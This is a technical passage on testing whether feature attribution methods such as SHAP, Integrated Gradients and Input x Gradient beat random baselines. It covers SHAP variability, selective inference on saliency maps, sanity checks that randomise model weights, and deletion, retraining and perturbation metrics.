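Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP scores vary from run to run on four tabular datasets. They kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times for each prediction, drawing 100 new reference inputs from the training data each time. In one case, the model rated a loan applicant a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. No feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th.

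The study used two null models to judge how large such disagreements are. The first is the uneven Dirichlet distribution mentioned earlier, which calibrates the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores. It divides a fixed total T among d features, with r of them getting a share ρ on average. The expected squared distance between two draws is

2T² / (κ + 1) · [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

where κ controls how closely the draws stay to that average. The study set T to 0.4. With ten features, three of them getting 70% of the total, the square root of this expression is 0.21 at κ = 5 and 0.13 at κ = 15. The choice of κ therefore has a large effect on what counts as a big disagreement.

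The second null model, the Mallows model, calibrates comparisons of rankings. It starts from one ordering of the features and slightly scrambles two copies of it to get two rankings. Each pair of features whose order is reversed from the original multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor q, which the study set between 0.3 and 0.5. Hwang and colleagues used this model for the overlap between two top-three sets and for rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives the top more weight.

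Neither model represents pure chance as the permutation test does. The two Mallows rankings are similar by design because they come from the same ordering. Hwang and colleagues also chose central settings that roughly match real SHAP results, so the models are a weak standard for judging whether those results vary too much. The researchers call the resulting ranges descriptive and say they aren't significance tests.

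The runs looked stable by Euclidean distance, and practically no pair exceeded the Dirichlet threshold. The rankings were much less stable. For a transformer model on a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, 49% of the comparisons between two runs exceeded the Mallows threshold for the top three features, which was so low that any change in the top three exceeded it. Even the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons, compared with 4.4% on a smaller German credit dataset. The rankings probably varied because many features had such similar scores that small changes could reorder them.

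This noise can look like a difference between methods. Suppose SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree about the leading feature for 40% of the borrowers. Two runs of SHAP disagree about as often, so the 40% would not be evidence that the methods differ. An analyst should run SHAP several times on each input, measure the EMD between the runs, and check whether the EMD between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is clearly larger.

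Noise also affects the distance from random. If a feature's true score is zero, a noisy estimate may be slightly positive or slightly negative, but its absolute value is always above zero. After normalising, features with no effect therefore get part of the total, and SHAP looks less concentrated than it should.

Using more reference inputs helps. In the credit example, raising their number from 100 to 1,600 lowered the share of comparisons above the threshold from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random reference inputs with cluster centres made the runs agree much more closely. However, 78% to 90% of the cluster-centre explanations on the same dataset had a top three that differed from the result with the full training data by more than the threshold. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

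### Choosing a region after seeing the data

A different kind of error is to use an attribution to pick out part of an input and then test that part on the same data. The method may have highlighted the part because noise made it look unusual, so an ordinary test will give too many false positives. Statisticians call this double dipping, and selective inference is a way to correct for it.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied a corrected significance test to brain scans. They used CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that support a network's classification, and compared the highlighted region with the same region in a healthy person's scan. An ordinary test estimates how often noise alone would produce a difference this large. The corrected test considers only images for which CAM would have highlighted the same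 region. This calculation is feasible because many image networks are piecewise linear, which makes it possible to find exactly where the highlighted region would change.

For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.03, low enough to count as a discovery, but the corrected p-value was 0.46. For a scan with a tumour, the corrected p-value was still only 0.0015. The null hypothesis in these examples is that the true signal, without noise, is the same in both scans at every pixel of the highlighted region. Miwa and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that only the average signal is the same. In that test, a scan without a tumour had an ordinary p-value of 0.00 and a corrected p-value of 0.78.

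*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to networks that process graphs. Each graph represents a recording of electrical brain activity and has 280 nodes, one for each of 28 sensors in each of 10 time windows. This version needs no healthy reference. The null hypothesis is that the average true signal is the same in the high-scoring nodes as in the low-scoring ones. The usual remedy for double dipping, selecting on one half of the data and testing on the other, can't be used because the explanation concerns a single recording. A standard correction for every possible selection would have to cover 3²⁸⁰ of them, which would leave the test almost no statistical power.

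Both methods assume normally distributed noise, and Nishino and colleagues note that transformer networks for graphs are hard to handle because parts of them aren't piecewise linear. A more important limit is that both hypotheses are about the input, not the model. A small p-value shows that the highlighted part of the scan really differs from the healthy one, but not that this part drove the model's output or that the attribution differs from a random one. A region drawn at random would also get a small p-value if it covered the tumour.

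The same error can occur in a comparison with random attributions, for example if the analyst tries three ground distances and reports the one with the largest effect. If the analyst didn't choose the distance in advance, they can correct for this by calculating all three effect sizes for each random attribution too, keeping the largest, and using those values as the null distribution.

### What to report

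*AGOP-IxG* is a good model for describing the attribution methods. It gives the number of steps for Integrated Gradients (50, with the gradient taken at the end of each step), the SHAP estimator and its 200 reference inputs, and the output explained, which is always the class the model predicted for the real input. A comparison with random attributions needs these details and several more:

- the model, the number of inputs and how the analyst chose them, and how many had a total score at or near zero
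- the reference input, and the rules for combining embedding dimensions and handling signs
- the kind of random attribution, its settings and the number of draws per input
- the version of EMD and the ground distance, and whether the analyst chose them before seeing the results
- for each method, the average distance, the average and standard deviation of the null distribution, the effect size, and the share of inputs with p ≤ 0.05
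- for each pair of methods, the average difference on the same inputs with a confidence interval, and the correction for multiple tests
- the distance between repeated runs of SHAP
- the null hypothesis in words

For Input x Gradient in the four-feature example, the core of such a report could read: "The positional EMD from the flat vector, with features one step apart in the order x₁ to x₄, was 0.75. Under the null hypothesis that all 12 arrangements of the same scores are equally likely, the mean EMD was 0.42 and the standard deviation was 0.19 (effect size 1.8, p = 1/6)."

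## When a large distance says nothing about the model

A rule that always gives the entire score to the first feature uses no information about the model. In the four-feature example, its attribution is (1, 0, 0, 0), and its positional EMD from the flat vector is 1.5. This is the largest distance possible with four features, and twice that of the highest-scoring real method.

| Attribution | Positional EMD from the flat vector | EMD with the 0-or-1 ground distance |
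|---|---|---|
| All credit to the first feature | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any of the three methods on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the rule's scores with shuffled scores doesn't reveal the problem either. In a text of 100 tokens, shuffling can put the entire score on any token, but only the first and last positions give a distance this large from the flat vector. The p-value is therefore 0.02, with an effect size of about 2.2. The rule gets this result on every text of that length, and a p-value of 0.05 or less on every text of at least 40 tokens.

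The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a model that adds up its four features, all equal to 1. Each feature contributes equally, and all three methods correctly give each one a quarter of the total, so the distance is zero and the p-value is 1. An unusually small distance would be no better as evidence of faithfulness than a large one. Random draws are almost never exactly flat, but an analyst can produce a flat vector without a model.

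### Preferences for words and positions

Some real attribution methods also favour certain positions, though less crudely than the first-feature rule. Kamp and colleagues measured these preferences in BERT and ModernBERT, two language models that read a whole text at once. They trained both as classifiers on randomly labelled strings of 20 tokens. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third arranged different punctuation marks in random order. The classifiers performed at chance because there was nothing to learn.

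For each string in the test set, the researchers recorded which token each of six methods scored highest. This gave one distribution over the 20 positions and another over the types of token. They compared these distributions with three measures based on the Jensen–Shannon distance:

- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between classifiers trained with different random seeds, so it shows how much a preference depends on the seed.
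- **Bias-agg** is the distance between the combined distribution of ten classifiers and a distribution with no preference.
- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between one method's combined distribution and those of the other five methods.

The table gives Bias-agg for the strings of full stops and commas.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
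|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In ModernBERT, the gradient alone strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated Gradients without the multiplication was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Preferences for particular tokens were stronger on the strings of different punctuation marks, where the gradient alone reached 0.56 in ModernBERT. Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT had weaker position preferences than BERT on two of the three datasets and stronger token preferences on all three.

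To compare the position patterns with chance, Kamp and colleagues also simulated a thousand sets of ten classifiers whose top tokens fell at random positions, and calculated Bias-cons for each set. The value for the real classifiers was significantly larger for every combination of model, method and dataset, with an average effect size of 3.3. Their attributions were clearly not random, although the classifiers had learned nothing that could predict a label. A comparison based on positional EMD could easily give the same kind of result.

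Some of these preferences may come from the classifiers rather than the attribution methods. A network trained on random labels can still respond more strongly to the first token, and a faithful attribution would show this. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Bias-agg doesn't separate the two sources. But all six methods explained the same classifiers, so the classifiers alone can't account for the gap between 0.53 and 0.11 in BERT.

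The researchers also suggest being suspicious of a method that disagrees with the rest. In all six model-dataset pairs, the method with the highest Bias-attr for position also had the highest Bias-agg. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most methods have almost no position bias, the most biased one will also be furthest from the others.

The position preferences were weaker on a task the models could learn. The classifiers recognised texts about causes and effects with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of them, so a method that always gave its top score to the sentence with the strongest signal would choose each position a third of the time. In BERT, the methods tended to favour the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. In ModernBERT, Bias-agg for those texts was only 0.01 to 0.03. These figures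 aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because there were three possible positions instead of 20.

### Replacing the trained weights

A more direct way to check whether an attribution depends on the model is to change the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the attributions with the originals at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its attributions with those of a classifier trained on the true labels.

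Some attributions barely changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap whichever layers were random. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. The gradient alone did change substantially.

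Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single small filter to show how edges can appear without any training. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are active, so the gradient changes, whatever the filter's weights are.

The results for Integrated Gradients and Input x Gradient depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The attributions for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But with signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

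The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. With a black reference input, both methods, like single-reference SHAP, give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. They tend to give bright pixels large scores.

This is a problem when comparing attributions with random ones, because normalising removes the signs. Suppose the input is (8, 1, 1, 0) and two unrelated models have gradients (1, −2, 1, 3) and (−2, 1, 3, 1).

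| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient scores | (8, −2, 1, 0) | (−16, 1, 3, 0) |
| Normalised attribution | (0.73, 0.18, 0.09, 0) | (0.80, 0.05, 0.15, 0) |
| Positional EMD from the flat vector | 1.14 | 1.15 |

Each of the first two features has effects in opposite directions in the two models, but the models' normalised attributions are only 0.13 apart. Both attributions are far from the flat vector mainly because the first feature has a value of 8.

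The classifiers trained on shuffled labels gave a similar result. The signs of the scores changed, but the shapes of the handwritten digits remained clear in both methods' heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate explanations.

### Why noise passes best

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that this test and an image-blurring test gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation did poorly when they randomised the model's weights, but it clearly outperformed Integrated Gradients and Input x Gradient when they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured the fall in the model's output. They traced the conflict partly to how the randomisation test measures similarity and partly to how it randomises the model.

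One of the similarity measures in the original test was the structural similarity index (SSIM). For the same patch of two heatmaps A and B, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in the patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two heatmaps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that if the averages are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The second factor is then C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). If C₂ is 0.001 and both variances are 0.05, for instance, that is about 0.01.

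Two heatmaps of independent random scores have zero covariance, so a random number generator would get nearly the best possible result on a test of whether explanations depend on the model. Gradients in deep networks also behave partly like noise, which helps explain why gradient-based methods did well. A low SSIM can't show how much of the change came from the new weights and how much from noise.

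EMD with the 0-or-1 ground distance has the same weakness. Two Dirichlet(1) draws over 100 features are 0.50 apart on average, so a method that returned such draws would seem to react strongly to random weights. The analyst can detect this by running the method twice on the trained model, because the two results would also be 0.50 apart on average. If the method has no random sampling, the analyst can instead run it on very slightly changed copies of the input.

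The other objection is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If these don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful attribution should give the grass a low score before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and both feed into the same unit through random weights. When the strong group pushes that unit up, the probability that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is about 3%.

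Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of ResNet-34, an image classifier, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. An attribution that changed completely would then misrepresent a model that had only partly changed.

Binder and colleagues still agree that changing the model should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passed once the researchers kept the signs of the attributions.

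### How the test has changed

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average the attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them. This made gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. On the image classifier VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

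The other repair randomises the entire model and measures the relative increase in the entropy of the attribution scores, rather than comparing heatmaps with each other. It assumes that a faithful explanation of a random model should look more disordered. A random attribution should show no increase, because it is already disordered. Hedström and colleagues included one as a control alongside ten methods, among them Integrated Gradients, Input x Gradient and GradientSHAP. The control ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still beat a few real methods by small margins. The rankings of the real methods also changed considerably between versions of the test. The attributions from every real method changed to some degree when the model was randomised, so all of these methods pass the yes-or-no check that Binder and colleagues recommend.

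Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) added a control in *GNN-VIEW* that helps to interpret the result. They explained a weather model's forecasts with Integrated Gradients and Input x Gradient, then repeated this for five copies of the model with entirely random weights. They compared the trained model's attributions with those of the random copies, and also compared the random copies' attributions with each other. The second comparison shows how much similarity comes from the input and the network's structure alone.

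For two forecasts during Hurricane Laura, the trained model's Integrated Gradients attributions were always less similar to the random copies' attributions than those were to each other. Training had therefore moved the attributions away from a shared untrained pattern. Both methods gave similar results on 50 random forecast targets and 50 targets with especially large errors. Lucatelli and colleagues also compared the hurricane attributions with the input. The spatial patterns were almost unrelated, but variables with larger input values tended to get a larger share of the attribution.

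The contrast with 2018 may come from the weather model, the reference input (the average climate) or the choice of measure. Lucatelli and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, because most scores were close to zero and would have inflated a rank correlation. A method can pass or fail depending on such choices, as other recent experiments confirm:

- In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), Integrated Gradients changed more than any other method when all the weights were random, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the original. A heatmap built into the model had a cosine of 0.96, which suggests almost no change. But its highest-scoring tenth overlapped with the original by only 11%, about what chance would give.
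- In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 had become random, while SSIM fell to about 0.5.

Cosine similarity is particularly misleading for normalised attributions with fairly even scores. For example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) rank the features in opposite order, but their cosine is 0.92.

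Normalising can also hide a change obvious in the raw scores. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomised Aurora, another weather model, in stages from the output to the input. By the end, Integrated Gradients gave an almost constant heatmap, and all the methods tested had lost nearly all their spatial variation. Normalising such scores can enlarge whatever pattern remains, so an analyst should report the totals for the trained and random models as well as the distance between their attributions.

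Some researchers now randomise the input too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) pairs random weights in ten layers with a test that shuffles the pixels of each image. An attribution should change in both cases, but a large change after the pixels are shuffled isn't evidence about the model, because an edge detector's output would change as well.

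*Playing the network backward* compares the calculations behind the heatmaps. It treats an attribution as a probability distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and measures the Hellinger distance between the distributions of the trained and random models. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no paths. The distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer became random, even when the heatmaps stayed similar. For an image transformer, the heatmap from one of the paper's own methods still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with the original heatmap when all the weights were random. Much of the change in the calculation was lost in producing the heatmap, so someone who sees only the heatmap doesn't benefit from it.

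### Edge detectors and blank maps

Edge detectors are also useful baselines when the researcher knows what an attribution should highlight. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in image classifiers by adding small patches to a few training images and changing those images' labels. A smiley emoji, for example, made the classifier label an image "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images with such patches and calculated the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's location.

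Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods, including one that estimates Shapley values by sampling, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. Integrated Gradients, Input x Gradient, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP did not. These four methods' scores may well be far from random, but an engineer looking for the planted patch would have done about as well or better with the edge detector, which ignores the classifier.

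The result changes if the measure is average absolute difference from the true location. Most methods then beat the edge detector on most images, but all except occlusion almost always lose to a blank map of zeros. The patch covers only about 8% of the image, so the blank map's average error is about 0.08. A heatmap that scored every patch pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1 would correlate perfectly with the true location but have a higher average error, about 0.09.

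A heatmap that scores worse than a blank map may still be useful. Highlighting one corner of the emoji might be enough to alert an engineer, and the classifier may rely only on that corner. But a heatmap can beat a blank map by marking a single correct pixel and nothing else. EMD can't be used for this comparison, because a blank map sums to zero and can't be normalised.

### Controls to add

Four controls can show whether a large distance from random comes from something other than the trained model.

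| Control | How to produce it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-position rule | Give all credit to the first or last feature, or use the method's average score at each position over other inputs | The method favours certain positions |
| Input-only map | Use an edge detector, each feature's absolute difference from the reference input, or the length of each token's embedding vector | The attribution copies the input |
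| Randomised model | Apply the method to copies of the network with random weights | The pattern comes from the network's structure and the input |
| Different output | Explain another class or another next word for the same input | The attribution is the same whatever the model predicts |

To check for a fixed-position rule, the analyst can compare the distance of the method's average attribution from the flat vector with the average distance of its individual attributions from the same vector. The first distance can't be larger than the second. If they are nearly equal under positional EMD, most of the distance may come from a pattern that is the same for every input. For the first-feature rule, they are exactly equal. The inputs should have the same length, and important words should be able to appear anywhere in them, because otherwise the model itself may have good reason to favour certain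 positions.

The analyst should normalise an input-only map in the same way as the real attribution. The EMD between the two can then be compared with the EMD between the real attribution and shuffled versions of the map. If the unshuffled map is much closer, the input explains part of the attribution. This isn't necessarily an error, since a model can rely on large input values, but the distance from random alone can't distinguish that reliance from a method copying the input.

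The analyst can replace the random attributions in the earlier test with those of, say, 99 randomised copies of the model. The null hypothesis is then that the trained model's attribution looks like an untrained network's. The analyst can reuse the copies for every input but must run the attribution method on each copy every time, so 19 copies may be more practical for a large model. Randomising all the layers is best, because of the problems with leaving some trained.

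The different-output control can fail when there are only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. All three methods then give the two classes the same scores with opposite signs, and the normalised attributions are identical. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the signs or using a model with more possible outputs. A language model is suitable because the influential words can differ between two possible next words, as they did for "liberal" and "conservative" in LLaMA-3.2.

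An attribution can pass these controls without describing the model. Suppose a program uses the digits of the model's weights and the name of the output to pick one feature in each input, and gives that feature the entire score. The choice would change with the weights, the input and the output, but it would not show which features the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey likewise regard tests with random weights and shuffled labels as necessary but not sufficient.

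## Testing whether attributions beat random ones at describing the model

An attribution that describes the model should help an analyst predict how the output changes when the input does. The most common test removes features in the order of their scores. This deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a filler, such as zero, and record the model's output.
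3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until only filler is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Repeat this with many random orders and compare the areas.

A small area is good, because removing the features that matter should make the output fall early. The insertion test instead starts with an input made entirely of filler and restores the features, highest score first, so a large area is good.

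The table shows the results of both tests on the four-feature example, f(x) = x₁²x₂ + x₃, with zero as the filler. Input x Gradient appears twice because it gives x₂ and x₃ the same score, so either could be ranked ahead of the other.

| Order | Output after 0 to 4 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley value: x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
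| Input x Gradient: x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input x Gradient: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 2, 1.25, 0.67, 0.25, 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three methods beat the random average on both tests. But 8 of the 24 possible orders have a deletion area of 0.50, the smallest possible, so a third of random orders do as well as the best method. As with the distance tests, an analyst needs to compare each method with the whole spread of random results, and to do so on many inputs.

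### Inputs the model has never seen

Removing features produces inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Critics often object that nobody can tell whether the output fell because the model lost information or because the input had become strange. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because the analyst replaced some features and that changed the output.

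Their own objection concerns readers' assumption that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an analyst tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. That token never appeared in the classifier's training for the task, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on random starting weights and other settings. The measured importance therefore depends on them too.

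Hase and colleagues therefore also train the model on altered inputs. To each batch they add copies of its texts that keep the original labels but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six text datasets. It makes the test more meaningful, but doesn't help an analyst who has to explain an existing model and can't retrain it.

Comparing real with random orders removes part of the problem, since both produce strange inputs, but those inputs can be strange in different ways. Removing pixels at random leaves small holes all over an image, while removing them in the order given by a smooth heatmap clears one compact area.

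### The filler can decide the winner

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test with over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs. They varied the filler, which they call the baseline (a third meaning of that word). Their fillers included zeros, average values, noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the filler.

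They proved that this happens even with linear models. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best order starts with x₂. Input x Gradient and Integrated Gradients also rank x₂ first. Suppose instead that the filler adds the same amount of noise to whichever feature the analyst removes. Noise in x₁ shifts the output three times as much as noise in x₂, so x₁ should come first, and the gradient alone gives the best order. Both orders describe the model correctly, but for different changes to the input.

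The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently over 11 fillers, but this was because a method could do well with any filler by quickly restoring a recognisable image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything familiar to the network. In the deletion test, most of the score came from images close to the originals. None of the existing fillers both removed the information and kept the images familiar. Picard and colleagues propose generating a filler image for each network that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero.

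Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) for using a method's own reference input as the filler, because the method's scores explain the difference from that input. This is fair to Integrated Gradients and SHAP but puts the plain gradient at a disadvantage, since it has no reference input. To compare attributions with random orders, an analyst can use the shared reference input first and then check whether the result holds with a second filler.

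### Retraining the model

Another way to make altered inputs resemble the training data is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in 2019. The analyst computes attributions for the whole dataset, replaces the highest-scoring features in every example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If the attributions gave the informative features the highest scores, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. But Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than random attributions.

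Cai and colleagues reproduced this result on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, Integrated Gradients, the gradient alone and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, all did worse than random removal. Cai and colleagues mainly blame the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the most positive scores first and those with large negative scores last. Pixels with large negative scores often lie on the object, and the new network can learn to recognise the object from them.

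Part of an object can lower the probability of the correct class because that probability also depends on the competing classes. Suppose three classes each have a logit of 0, and so a probability of 1/3. A patch of the image adds 1 to the logit of the correct class, 2 to that of a similar class and nothing to the third. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.33 to 0.24. An attribution for that probability should therefore give the patch a negative score, even though the patch raised the correct class's logit.

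Removing pixels by absolute score changed the result, as expected if this explanation is right. In one comparison with Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 6% lower after this removal than after random removal. Normalised attributions avoid the problem because they also rank features by absolute score.

Cai and colleagues also reversed the test by giving the new model only the highest-scoring features, so higher accuracy is better. To save time and stay close to the original network, they retrained only its last layer. Their final measure is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the features with the highest scores and one for removing those with the highest absolute scores. Random scores should give an area of about zero, because keeping random features is equivalent to removing random features.

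On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the area was 13.0 for Input x Gradient and 21.5 for Integrated Gradients. Expected gradients, the calculation behind GradientSHAP, scored 20.7. On Swin-T, an image transformer, Input x Gradient fell to 2.1. Integrated Gradients fell to 3.3, and its curves nearly coincided with those for random removal. Expected gradients still scored 15.6.

Saturation is one possible cause. If the output is flat along most of the path from the reference input, Integrated Gradients averages mostly uninformative gradients. Effects can also cancel out. For f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0, although changing either alone changes the output. The Shapley values are also 0 because each feature raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second. Cai and colleagues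 found that adding noise to the points on the path raised the area for Integrated Gradients to about 30 on both networks.

Part of the case for the reversed test is circular, because it relies on the test ranking Integrated Gradients above the simpler methods, as theory predicts. The comparison with random removal is better evidence, since it doesn't require assuming which method should perform best.

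Retraining also makes redundant features hard to judge. *AGOP-IxG* applied ROAR to data on income and credit card defaults, averaging absolute scores into one ranking of the features. For four of the five methods, removing the top 5% to 10% of features raised accuracy on the income data from 81.5% to about 82%. The retrained model could probably rely on other columns that carried the same information. The five methods' areas differed by less than 0.01 on both datasets, and the paper includes no random ranking, so the results don't show whether any method beat chance.

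### Metrics that can't recognise noise

Researchers can also use a random attribution to test the metric. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applied four common removal metrics to ten attribution methods and to uniform random scores. The random scores looked about as good as the real methods and beat some of them. Integrated Gradients came first on the three metrics that remove high-scoring pixels first, but last on the one that removes low-scoring pixels first.

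For example, removing the top 30% of pixels from a photograph of a linnet lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether a real method or a random number generator had chosen them. Removing the other 70% could hardly separate the methods any further.

Wu and colleagues propose the SaCo metric, which removes groups of pixels one at a time instead of cumulatively. The analyst sorts the pixels by score, divides them into, say, ten equal groups, and replaces each group in turn with the image's average colour. For every pair of groups, replacing the one with the higher total score should lower the model's confidence at least as much as replacing the other. If it does, SaCo adds the difference between their total scores; otherwise it subtracts it. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a value between −1 and 1.

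Suppose three groups have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two, 0.2 and 0.3, are added. The second group has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference of 0.1 is subtracted. SaCo is the result, 0.4, divided by the sum of the three differences, 0.6, which is about 0.67.

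Random scores had a SaCo of almost zero on all three datasets. On ImageNet photographs, with the pixels split into ten groups, Integrated Gradients scored 0.16. This was better than chance but far below the 0.46 of the best method, which combines attention weights with gradients. Shifted copies of the real heatmaps would be a stricter control than giving each pixel an independent random score, which spreads every group thinly across the whole image, so the groups have similar effects.

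*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses an image generator to keep the altered images realistic. The generator repaints the 10% to 50% of patches with the highest attribution scores, using the name of the classifier's second-choice class as its prompt. The attribution gets credit if the classifier switches to that class, and more credit if the classifier's evidence for the class lies in the repainted patches or in places that already supported it.

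To compare this metric with older ones, the researchers rescale each metric's results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then take the absolute difference between the real methods' average and the random score. On the image classifier VGG, this distance was 0.55 for repainting, 0.42 for blurring, 0.18 for deleting pixels and 0.10 for filling them with average colours. On an image transformer, the distance was nearly the same for repainting (0.57) and average colours (0.54).

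Distance from random is a questionable way to judge a metric. Because it is an absolute difference, a metric that placed every real method below random could get an excellent result. The image generator also repaints scattered single pixels poorly, and the paper describes the switch to patches as crucial. Random patches are scattered too, so they may score badly partly because the generator can't generate a convincing animal in them, and not because of anything the classifier does.

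### Tests on language models

For language models, a second model can rewrite the text so that it stays fluent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, did this with Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google that classified film reviews and news. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and had an editor model fill the gaps to change Gemma's answer. If the answer stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution should need less masking to change the answer.

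They tested one version of Gemma fine-tuned for each task and one trained to follow general instructions. For the instruction-trained version, replacing words with mask tokens made over 90% of the inputs less likely than almost any original sentence. With the editor models, the share was 1% to 11%.

With fine-tuned Gemma, Input x Gradient clearly beat random masking on film reviews, but Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did not. With the instruction-following version, no method consistently beat random masking on news topics.

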